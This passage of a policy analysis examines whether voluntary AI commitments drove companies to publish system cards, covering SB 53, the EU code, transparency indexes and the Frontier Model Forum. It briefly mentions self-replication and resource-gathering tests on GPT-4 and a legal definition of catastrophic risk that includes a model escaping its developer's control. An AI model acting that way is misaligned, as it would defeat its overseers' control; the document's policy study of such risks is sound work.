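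These scores are low, but the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its rules, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also give a more forgiving benchmark, the 54% that a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion. That is three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from measures that at least one company had already written down. Many frameworks also leave important decisions open by attaching phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps like pausing development, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had broken its promise.

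Anthropic, which wrote its first framework long before the Seoul summit, received the highest score, and Cohere, which published in the last days before the deadline, received the lowest. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but this is what one would expect if the pledge did more to get companies to publish frameworks than to make those frameworks good.

Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For each change that mattered, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it, and answered yes, no or partly. "Partly" means that the company mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what had changed or in which direction.

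The study reports two rates of undisclosed change:

*strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes = 64%*

*lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes = 30%*

Companies properly announced about 36% of material changes, mentioned about 34% in vague terms and left out about 30%. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were also less open about these changes. On the strict measure, they made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

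The figures depend on many small judgements about what counts as a material change. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no second person coded the entries independently. One of those judgements accounts for the gap between the strict and lenient rates. Even at the lenient rate, companies failed to mention nearly a third of the material changes.

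The graders of the Future of Life Institute index reached a similar view. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, and concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

A deadline for system cards would probably have had similar results. More companies would have published on time, and some of the cards would have been thin. Cards do have an advantage over frameworks, because they report tests of a model that people can already use, so researchers can repeat some of the tests and check whether the company described its model fairly. A framework is a promise about future models, which a company can quietly soften before the promise comes due.

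### From the pledges to law

The White House signatories said that their promises would last until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Defenders of the pledge can therefore fairly argue that it should be judged by what came after it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the code of practice attached to the European Union's AI Act now both deal with reports on individual models.

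Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of them must publish a transparency report on its website before or at the moment it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For a smaller developer, this report can be very short:

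- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and kinds of output it supports;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A developer whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. "Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

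*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill under which a company can comply by putting the required information in a system card or model card. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The White House commitment let companies leave things out without saying so. Under the bill, a large developer that fails to publish a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

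The European code differs in being tied to a binding law, the AI Act. Companies sign the code voluntarily, but signing is one way to show that they comply with the Act, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories write a model report for each model that could pose "systemic" risks. The report contains a description of the model and how it behaves, the company's assessment of the risks and its measures against them, its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable, and reports from any outside evaluators.

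The code requires the company to send this report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for such models, but not to publish it in full. The company has to publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is as safe as one already assessed.

| | Sixth White House commitment | SB 53, large developers | EU code of practice |
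|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the report | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| When it is due | No deadline | At or before release | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, where responsible to publish | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Yes, in detail |
| Fairness and bias | Yes | No | Only if the company treats them as a systemic risk |
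| Outside evaluators | Not mentioned | How far they took part | Their reports, where they exist |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act |

### Whether the laws copied the pledges

Judging by the table, lawmakers do not seem to have copied SB 53 from the White House commitments. Both call for a public report on each major model, but SB 53 omits the White House's items on social effects and red-teaming and adds a deadline and a penalty. If lawmakers had used the sixth commitment as their template, they would probably have kept more of its list, as the G7 did in the Hiroshima code.

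The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the bill's inspiration to other sources: the EU AI Act, a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed, and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that he had vetoed in 2024. California was also trying to improve an existing practice. The committee noted that developers typically disclosed risks in model cards when they released a model, but that the cards varied so much in depth that some models could look safer than they were.

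Anthropic supported the bill on the same grounds. It told the committee that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and gave its own system cards as an example. It also warned that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on disclosure to compete. Anthropic had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, which makes its warning awkward for anyone who believes the pledges were enough.

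A wider comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a similar picture. It examines nine texts: six state bills, the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. The stricter proposals failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement that none of the newer state bills includes. SB 53 lost a requirement for outside audits before it passed.

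The researchers found four duties in all nine texts. Developers must have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. A public report on each model is not among the four. If any voluntary pledge influenced the law, the Seoul commitments are therefore a more likely source than the White House ones, and the law took the safety framework from them. However, the comparison didn't include the White House commitments, so it can't rule out that they influenced the law directly.

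CSIS explains the similarities as "coevolution". The same few companies commented on every text, and some of the same experts helped to write them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for instance, was vice-chair of the European working group on transparency and co-wrote the report on which California based SB 53. This spread of ideas through shared experts fits what DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure. The Biden White House's clearest influence on the state bills is the computing threshold, which came from an executive order of October 2023 rather than from the voluntary commitments.

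Defenders of the pledges can reasonably respond that the pledges still deserve credit for the law if lawmakers copied what companies were already doing, and companies were doing it because of the pledges. This could well be partly true. But it depends on the pledges having caused the practice, and the main evidence for that is OpenAI's reply and a few others like it. That evidence is weak, and the argument from law cannot make up for it.

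The pledges may have helped modestly by making the law easier to pass. A company that has publicly promised to report on its models can hardly argue that reporting is impossible or ruinous. The industry groups that opposed parts of SB 53 objected to the size of the penalties, the risk to trade secrets and the focus on large developers. In the passages the committee quoted, they did not object to publishing model reports as such. But years of system cards would have weakened the case against reporting even without a pledge, so this effect, too, is hard to credit to the White House alone.

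### Reports published since the laws took effect

Since January 2026, California can fine a large developer that releases a frontier model without a public report. A company that is honoring its White House commitment would have had to publish most of the risk findings even without it.

The law probably influenced companies before it took effect. They had the final European code from July 2025 and the signed text of SB 53 from that September, which gave them time to prepare. The Future of Life Institute index found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or expanded their safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some system cards from late 2025 may also have resulted partly from these preparations.

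Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 shows this influence. Anthropic says it covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, neither of which is among the thresholds in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The EU code, unlike the American bills, covers large-scale manipulation. Zhu found that Anthropic's promise in the framework to explain any material change within thirty days follows the wording of the California statute almost exactly. This match is better evidence than the one between OpenAI's reply and the White House list, because Anthropic wrote the framework to comply.

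SB 53 doesn't cover every system card. CSIS reports that by May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI models, had identified only three models above the law's computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number may be higher, because companies often don't disclose how much computing their models used. For many releases, an outsider can't tell whether the company had a legal duty to report. A cautious company may publish a card anyway, without a clear legal duty and not necessarily because of the old pledge.

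It is also debatable whether the White House promise is still in force. SB 53, a state law on catastrophic risk, doesn't obviously regulate "the same issues", since the pledge also covered fairness and bias. On a strict reading, the signatories must still publish that part of the report. Bias results are thus among the few parts of a 2026 system card that the White House commitment calls for and SB 53 does not. But Mitchell and colleagues had already asked for results broken down by demographic group in their original model card proposal, five years before the White House commitments.

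## The view that companies copied one another

Companies had begun to report bias results before the White House pledge of July 2023. People who think system cards spread by imitation say companies had also begun to report most of what the pledge listed. In their view, the pledge described model reports that the leading companies already published, and later companies copied those leaders rather than following the pledge. If so, system cards would have spread without the pledge, though perhaps more slowly.

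It is fairly easy to show that the practice of publishing system cards predates the commitments, but harder to show that companies then copied one another, because they rarely say so.

### From a conference paper to GPT-4

Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at an academic conference in January 2019. They expected the format to become more useful as more developers adopted it, because buyers could then compare models and developers could measure their own work against others'. That gave a company a reason to use the same format as its rivals.

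Model cards caught on among programmers who share models online, few of whom had probably promised a government anything. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses 32,000 model cards and lists resources that support them, including a web tool that builds a card from scratch, a community guidebook and a lesson on the teaching site Code.org. Adding a card also moderately increased a model's downloads, which gave people a small incentive to write one.

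Large companies used the format too. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, with sections on the model's version, uses, performance and limitations, according to the privacy association IAPP. In February 2022, Meta called model cards "a broadly accepted standard for model documentation".

Meta made that remark while introducing the name "system card." Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype card explaining to users how Instagram orders the posts in their feeds. Meta argued that people can't learn what a product does with a model from a card about that model alone, since the same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed that a system card should describe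 the components of a system, how they interact and how they use people's data. Meta's prototype did not cover dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI used the name later that year for a different kind of document. It released its image generator DALL-E 2 with a paper on "Risks and Limitations", which OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to under the file name "system-card". The paper gives early findings on the model's risks and the safeguards against them. The risks OpenAI cited include disinformation, explicit images, and gender and racial bias, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*.

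This was a change for OpenAI. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had let selected companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still probing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told the article's writer a year earlier that perhaps this should change for future models. Agarwal later co-led the work on GPT-4's system card, according to the credits in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

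OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, was a much larger effort. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and more than fifty took part. They tested an early version with few safeguards, and OpenAI compared it with the version it released. The card covers twelve risk areas, from invented facts to weapons, privacy and the economy. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were "limited" and "brittle in some cases".

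OpenAI credited "the concepts of model cards and system cards" in a footnote to the GPT-4 card, and the reference list of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes both the paper by Mitchell and colleagues and Meta's post of February 2022. This is direct evidence that, four months before the White House announcement, one company took an idea from others. But OpenAI took the name and the general idea and filled the document with material that neither Google's researchers nor Meta had asked for.

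On 30 November 2022, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2022), also announced its own form of AI documentation, "AI Service Cards", which set out a service's intended uses, limitations and design choices. The first three covered AWS tools for matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing English speech. VentureBeat presented the cards as Amazon catching up on responsible AI and quoted a comment that companies without transparency "won't be competitive". This fits the view that Amazon copied other companies, but requests for documentation from business customers would produce the same result.

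### The five models that the pledge named

The July 2023 text exempted GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2, the five models it named as the frontier. If their developers had reported on them before 21 July, the pledge described an existing practice.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) is an independent ranking that helps show what the companies had disclosed. It scored ten developers on a hundred yes-or-no indicators, one group of which covers risks. The scores were based only on public information, and the companies could contest them. The index came out in October 2023, so the scores may reflect some documentation that companies added after signing.

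| Model | Report before 21 July 2023? | Contents, compared with the sixth commitment | Risk indicators met, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Yes, a system card in March 2023 | All four items | 57% |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Yes, a system card in 2022 | Risks, limitations and bias | Not scored |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Very probably, a model card that month | A red-teaming result in the launch post; honesty tests in the card | 29% |
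| PaLM 2 (Google) | Probably | Strong on capabilities, thin on risks | 29% |
| Titan (Amazon) | No sign of one | Almost nothing | 0% |

GPT-4 is the clearest case. Its card contains all four items of the sixth commitment. The White House text's first commitment also lists five subjects that deserve particular attention in red-teaming, and OpenAI had already covered all five in March.

| Subject in the first White House commitment | Where OpenAI had covered it |
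|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Section on conventional and unconventional weapons |
| Cyber capabilities | Section on cybersecurity |
| Interaction with other systems and use of tools | Section on interactions with other systems |
| Models making copies of themselves | Test by the Alignment Research Center |
| Bias and discrimination | Section on harms of representation and quality of service |

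Whoever drafted the White House commitment had probably read OpenAI's GPT-4 card or talked to the same experts, because the list of risks includes self-replication, which OpenAI itself called speculative and few developers were testing for. The list also includes cyberattacks and bias, but any official worried about AI might have thought of those. It omits economic impacts, people's overreliance on the model and the acceleration of AI development, which all have sections in OpenAI's card.

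The evidence on Claude 2 is a little less firm. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 2* (11 July 2023), reports that the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on an internal red-teaming test. Anthropic also wrote a model card, which very probably came out with the model. Anthropic's later appendix for Claude 2.1 refers to the card and updates its honesty results, but does not date it. Anthropic launched Claude 2 only ten days before the White House announcement and must have known by then what it was about to sign, so the pledge could have influenced this card, though not OpenAI's.

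For PaLM 2, Google met 80% of the index's indicators on capabilities, 40% on safeguards and 29% on risks, the same as Anthropic for Claude 2. Google had long written model cards, so much of this documentation probably dates from before the pledge, though it's impossible to tell how much from a score published in October.

Titan fails the test, since Amazon scored 12 out of 100, the lowest total of the ten developers, and met none of the risk indicators. The model had barely reached the market, though. SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out new Titan AI models for image and text generation* (2023) reported that two Titan text models became generally available only on 29 November. Amazon's 2022 service cards covered three narrow tools, none of them a language model.

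Before the pledge, OpenAI was already following the practice in full, and Anthropic and probably Google were following it in part, but not all the leading companies shared it. Bommasani and colleagues found that many developers described their models' strengths, but only two of the ten demonstrated any limitations. The sixth commitment included disclosing limitations, so the pledge may have made a difference among companies that had been describing only strengths.

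### How the name and the format spread

The name "system card" did not come from governments. The White House text and the Hiroshima code both call the documents "transparency reports". *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and none is titled "transparency report". Official usage seems to have followed the companies' usage. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, explained system cards using the example of a system that computes a ranking, which is Meta's original sense of the term.

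Anthropic changed its label slowly. It used "model card" for Claude 2 and kept the name for the *Claude 3 Model Card* of March 2024. By Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, it was publishing a "system card", about nineteen months after the pledge and almost two years after OpenAI's card for GPT-4. In October 2026, it had a system card even for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to its larger models.

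Fakier describes this as simple imitation in *System Cards Go Hard*, a post on the software company Promptfoo's blog, writing that OpenAI started publishing system cards and Anthropic "followed suit". The dates are consistent with this account, but they show only that Anthropic adopted a label OpenAI was already using. Anthropic had published reports on its models for at least a year and a half before it began calling them system cards.

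Other companies have kept their own names for these documents. In December 2024, AWS (2024) was still issuing "AI Service Cards", by then for general models such as Amazon Nova as well as narrow tools. Google published a "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro and put most of its safety argument in a separate report. Meta, which invented the term "system card", had announced 22 of them for Facebook and Instagram three weeks before the pledge, as Fortune (2023) reported. Its *System cards* page later covered its text and image generators too, but Meta called its document for the Muse Spark model a "Safety & Preparedness Report".

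Documents called "system cards" also differ in content. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 covers a product made of several models and a router that selects which one answers a request. OpenAI therefore had to specify which parts it had mainly tested. Anthropic uses "system card" in an overlapping sense, for a document about a model's capabilities and safety evaluations.

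The contents have converged more than the titles. Samadi finds that the companies now build their case in much the same way. They condense test results into scores or risk labels, compare these with thresholds in a safety framework, add selected evidence and outside assessments, and conclude that release is acceptable. The subjects recur as well:

| | OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Anthropic, Claude 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro |
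|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting alone or automating AI research | Self-replication | Autonomy | AI research and development |
| Thresholds from a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's card covered the first three subjects before any of the other companies published these reports, as one would expect if they learned from it. The order was different for the fourth row. OpenAI released GPT-4 before it had a safety framework, and Anthropic published one before OpenAI did. OpenAI's later card for GPT-4o included a scorecard, based on its own framework, that rated the model's overall risk as medium because of its ability to persuade. So if companies were copying one another, OpenAI did some of the copying too.

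Much of this resemblance could have arisen without copying. Any developer of a model with extensive chemistry knowledge has a reason to test whether it can help someone make a weapon. The White House text also called for companies to test for biological and cyber risks, and the Seoul commitments called for them to set thresholds. Meta's report on Muse Spark, for example, compares the model's risk before and after safeguards under Meta's own framework. Meta published its first framework in the same month as the Seoul deadline, so a government pledge may well have led to that part of the report.

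Outside testers probably also spread practices between companies. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team tested GPT-4, later became METR, and has since contributed to Anthropic's system cards. When the same specialists work for several companies, they bring the same questions and methods. The American and British governments' safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model, so officials can also carry tests from one company to another, whether or not the companies have made a pledge.

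Companies can also copy what others leave out. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI refused to disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used. In the 2023 index, the seven companies that kept their models' weights private, including OpenAI, averaged only 9% on the indicators that cover data, labour and computing. A company that copied GPT-4's documentation would have written at length about risks and disclosed little about how it built the model. Later system cards largely follow that pattern, although commercial secrecy alone could explain it.

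Rankings make imitation easier because they show each company what its rivals disclose. Bommasani and colleagues advised developers to imitate their rivals in this way. Of their 100 indicators, 82 were met by at least one developer, but the highest score was 54, so a company could raise its score a great deal just by adopting what others already did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, and the top score from 54 to 85. Some of the increase came from the ranking itself, because companies wrote standardised reports for it and disclosed previously unpublished information.

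This improvement looks more like the work of outside researchers who used competition between companies than a result of the White House pledge. The index gave companies a detailed list of what was missing and a public score, and the pledge provided neither. This is close to peer emulation, except that outside researchers scored the companies. Defenders of the pledge could still claim the improvement, because it came within a year of the pledge.

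### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House announcement. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes the Forum's aims, which included identifying best practices and enabling "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the pledge but were not founding members of the Forum.

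An association like this could spread system cards by letting the staff who write them compare drafts and methods. Members can also agree on what a test for biological risk should measure, and their cards will then report similar results. A company that lags also hears about it from its peers, which may be more uncomfortable than hearing it from a campaign group.

The early evidence does not show that the Forum made companies' disclosures more alike. Bommasani and colleagues compared which indicators each company met and missed, and found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were very similar. Their index appeared less than three months after the Forum's launch, so these companies almost certainly disclosed similar things before they formed it. The Forum may have kept them similar afterwards, but Google's continued use of short model cards and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" suggest that the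 founders never settled on a common format.

The Forum also complicates the argument that companies copied one another, because the pledge required signatories to set up or join such a body. Ee and O'Brien add that the White House's support for sharing information may have eased worries about antitrust law, which can punish competitors for coordinating. But the four rivals founded the Forum only five days after the pledge, so they must have been planning it while the pledge was still under discussion, and they might have gone ahead without one.

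### Companies that signed and companies that did not

If companies copy their rivals, we would expect those that never signed to publish reports too. The eight developers below include some that signed both sets of commitments, some that signed only the Seoul set and some that signed neither.

| Company | White House | Seoul | First system card or comparable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | GPT-3 model card; first system card in 2022, for DALL-E 2 |
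| Anthropic | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | Claude 2 model card, very probably July 2023 |
| Google | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | Example model cards in its researchers' 2018 paper |
| Meta | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 | Instagram system card, February 2022; Llama 2 model card, July 2023 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 21 May 2024 | Not established |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | 21 May 2024 | Not established |
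| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not established |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not established |

A company with an open date may still have published something. AI developers often release technical papers that describe a model's performance but include little about safety tests, and whether such a paper counts as a model report is a matter of judgement. Counting the early entries for Google and Meta is also a judgement, because a card for a smile detector or an Instagram feed is very different from a report on a chatbot.

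Based on the completed half of the table, all four White House signatories had probably published some kind of model report before they signed. The pledge therefore probably didn't cause their first reports, or any lead those reports gave them over the other four companies. It could still have led them to report on more models, or in more detail.

A bigger difficulty than having only eight companies to compare is that the four signatories differed from the others in ways besides the pledge. The White House chose companies that were already prominent. Three of the four that did not sign at the White House are Chinese, with a different government, different customers and different rivals. Any of these differences could affect what a company publishes. They could therefore explain the result even if all four signatories turned out to have published before all four of the others. There are 8!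 ÷ (4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose which four of the eight come first, so that order would occur by luck only once in seventy times, but it would not show that the pledge was the cause.

The comparison is also a weak test of imitation. If DeepSeek published a card that looked like OpenAI's, it might have copied OpenAI, or its customers might have asked for one. If it published nothing, it might not have seen OpenAI as a company to copy. A better test would need companies of similar size, in the same country, releasing similar models, only some of which had signed. The White House had recruited most of the large American developers, which left few comparable companies that had not signed.

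The 2023 transparency index gives a second, equally small comparison. Six of its ten developers had signed in July and two had signed in September. The other two, Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had not signed at all. Averaging the published scores for the July signatories and for these two gives:

| | Six July signatories | Two non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all areas | 36% | 36% |
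| Risks | 29% | 15% |
| Safeguards | 40% | 0% |

The signatories were no more open overall, but they disclosed more about risks and safeguards, which is closer to what the pledge asked for. The pledge shouldn't get credit for this, because OpenAI's score rests largely on a card from March, before the pledge. The signatories also differed widely. OpenAI and Meta each met 57% of the risk indicators, while Amazon and Inflection met none, although all four had made the same promise on the same day. Only two companies in the comparison hadn't signed, so a single new model card could have changed the result.

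### Whether copying and pledging can be separated

Defenders of the pledges can accept that OpenAI's card came first and still make a good case that the pledge helped turn one company's practice into something expected of its rivals. OpenAI published the GPT-4 card in March 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies in May, and seven companies promised reports with the same four kinds of content in July. On this view, the leading companies influenced the pledge's text, and the others learned from it what to copy.

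The list of frontier models is some evidence that the companies helped with the drafting. It includes Claude 2, which was ten days old, and Titan, whose text models most customers could not yet use. It seems more likely that Anthropic and Amazon supplied or checked these names than that officials picked them up from the news. Companies that negotiate a promise have good reason to steer it towards things they already do. Both sides would therefore expect the match between the GPT-4 card and the White House list.

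The reply is more convincing for some companies than for others. OpenAI published a system card for DALL·E 3 on 3 October 2023, less than three months after signing, but it had already published one for DALL·E 2 without a pledge. Anthropic and Google could read OpenAI's card themselves, and Anthropic's later switch to the name "system card" suggests that it took the term from OpenAI or Meta, since the White House never used it.

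The pledge could have mattered most for Amazon, which signed with no apparent report on its main language model and was publishing cards for general models by the end of 2024. But those cards continued a series that Amazon had begun eight months before the pledge, under the same name. Amazon also did not mention the cards when the Brennan Center asked how it had kept its promise on public reporting.

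## The view that each company decides for itself

Amazon's record also fits the simpler explanation that the company published what suited it, in its own format and at its own pace. Researchers led from Stanford University think this is broadly true of the whole industry. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of their ranking, they argue that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how much priority it gives to disclosure, and they attribute most of the differences between companies to "organizational choice, rather than structural constraints". They think outside pressure is too weak to make a company say much about how it builds its models, and that nothing stops a company from publishing nearly everything.

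The best evidence for this view is how differently companies behave in similar circumstances. If some companies report far more than others that made the same promise, the promise can't explain the difference.

That reasoning is sound, but a wide gap between signatories shows only that a pledge did not make them alike. The pledge may still have affected all of them. Suppose two companies sign a pledge to report seven items. Without it, the first would have reported five and the second none. The pledge leads each to add two, so the first now reports seven and the second two. The gap of five is entirely due to the companies' own choices, yet the pledge produced four of the nine items now public.

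### Sixteen signatories scored on one pledge

The most thorough study of how companies behaved under one pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. Klyman and Bommasani also worked on the transparency index, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The researchers turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

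Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four researchers on the study then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. Two people awarding points at random, at the study's overall rate, would agree about half the time, so the 75.6% is weaker evidence of reliable scoring than it sounds. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

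| Company | Signed | Forum member | Score on all 30 indicators | Points on the seven reporting indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83.3% | 5 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80.0% | 7 |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 76.7% | 6 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73.3% | 5 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% | 6 |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% | 5 |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53.3% | 6 |
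| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50.0% | 6 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50.0% | 4 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 46.7% | 3 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43.3% | 5 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 40.0% | 3 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% | 3 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 36.7% | 3 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% | 4 |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% | 1 |

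The two versions of Wang and colleagues' study give different averages. The full version gives 52% in the summary and 52.3% in the results, while the shorter conference version gives 54% and 53.3%, respectively. The individual points in the full version add up to 256 out of 480, or 53.3%. The two versions also give different averages for the September signatories, 42.5% and 44.6%, and the individual points support 44.6%.

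A low score does not always mean that a company broke its promise. A company that guards its model weights carefully but says nothing about it gets no points for security. Some high scores are also nearly automatic. Fourteen companies got full points for marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because their main models produce neither. Without the four indicators on that subject, the average would be 47%.

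The results on public reporting are easier to interpret, because the sixth commitment is the only one in which the companies promised to publish something. If a company published nothing about the safety tests on a model the pledge covered, it broke that promise, whatever it did in private.

### What the signatories reported about their models

Wang and colleagues divided the sixth commitment into seven indicators.

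| What the company reports | Companies that did so, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Companies averaged 64% on these seven indicators, their second-best result on any commitment. They earned 86% of the possible points on the first four but 35% on the last three, which cover the material that distinguishes a system card from ordinary product documentation.

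Companies have good business reasons to publish most of the first four items. Every company described what its model can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Adobe earned the point with a press release, and Inflection with sample exchanges between a user and its chatbot. Most companies also listed forbidden uses, often in terms of service or usage policies that they would have wanted for legal reasons anyway. Because companies had these other reasons to publish, the points are weak evidence that the pledge had an effect.

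OpenAI had the highest score overall but missed two of the easier indicators. The researchers found that its o1 system card discussed several safety problems but did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively. OpenAI's usage policies listed what people must not do with its models, but the researchers found no description of what the models are suited for. A company can publish a long report on safety tests and still leave out intended use, which the original two-page model card included.

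The zero does seem harsh. Cohere earned the limitations point by listing the languages its model supports, and Google earned it with a short section at the end of a technical report. Only Anthropic earned all seven points.

The researchers were also strict about safety evaluations, giving a point only to companies that reported tests for severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, rather than only for toxic or biased answers. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published some safety results but got no point. The White House text commits companies to reporting safety evaluations "including in areas such as dangerous capabilities", so it is debatable whether ordinary safety tests are enough. If they are, ten companies met this part of the pledge instead of five.

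The gap is clearer on adversarial testing, because the companies pledged to report the results. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all described how they had tried to make their models misbehave, but the researchers found that none of them reported what happened. Describing the method reassures readers that the company took some care without helping them judge whether the model is safe to use.

None of these zeros proves a breach, because the researchers scored each company's flagship whether or not the pledge covered it. The July wording probably did not commit Microsoft to report on its flagship, Phi-4, a small model that did not lead the market. But the scope clause can't explain all the differences, because the seven July signatories accepted identical wording and their public reporting scores still ranged from three points for Inflection to seven for Anthropic. The Stanford-led researchers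 have this kind of difference in mind.

### Early signing and Forum membership

The July signatories averaged 69.0% across all indicators, compared with 44.6% for the September signatories. This gap is weak evidence that the pledge changed what companies did, because the July group had only two more months to act on it and both groups had at least fifteen. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the commitments better suited the July companies' existing business practices.

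There is another possible explanation. Six of the seven July signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Forum members averaged 74.4%, and the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. Early signing and Forum membership overlap almost completely:

| | Forum member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 6 companies, average 74.4% | 1 company (Inflection), 36.7% |
| Signed in September 2023 | None | 8 companies, average 44.6% |

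We would isolate the effect of signing early by comparing companies that signed at different times but have the same Forum membership status. Inflection is the only early signatory outside the Forum, and it scored 7.9 points below the average for the September companies, which are also outside the Forum. We would isolate the effect of the Forum by comparing early signatories that joined with those that did not. The members are 37.7 points ahead, but this comparison also depends on Inflection alone.

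*gap between the cohorts: 69.0 − 44.6 = 24.4 points*

*the same gap outside the Forum: 36.7 − 44.6 = −7.9 points*

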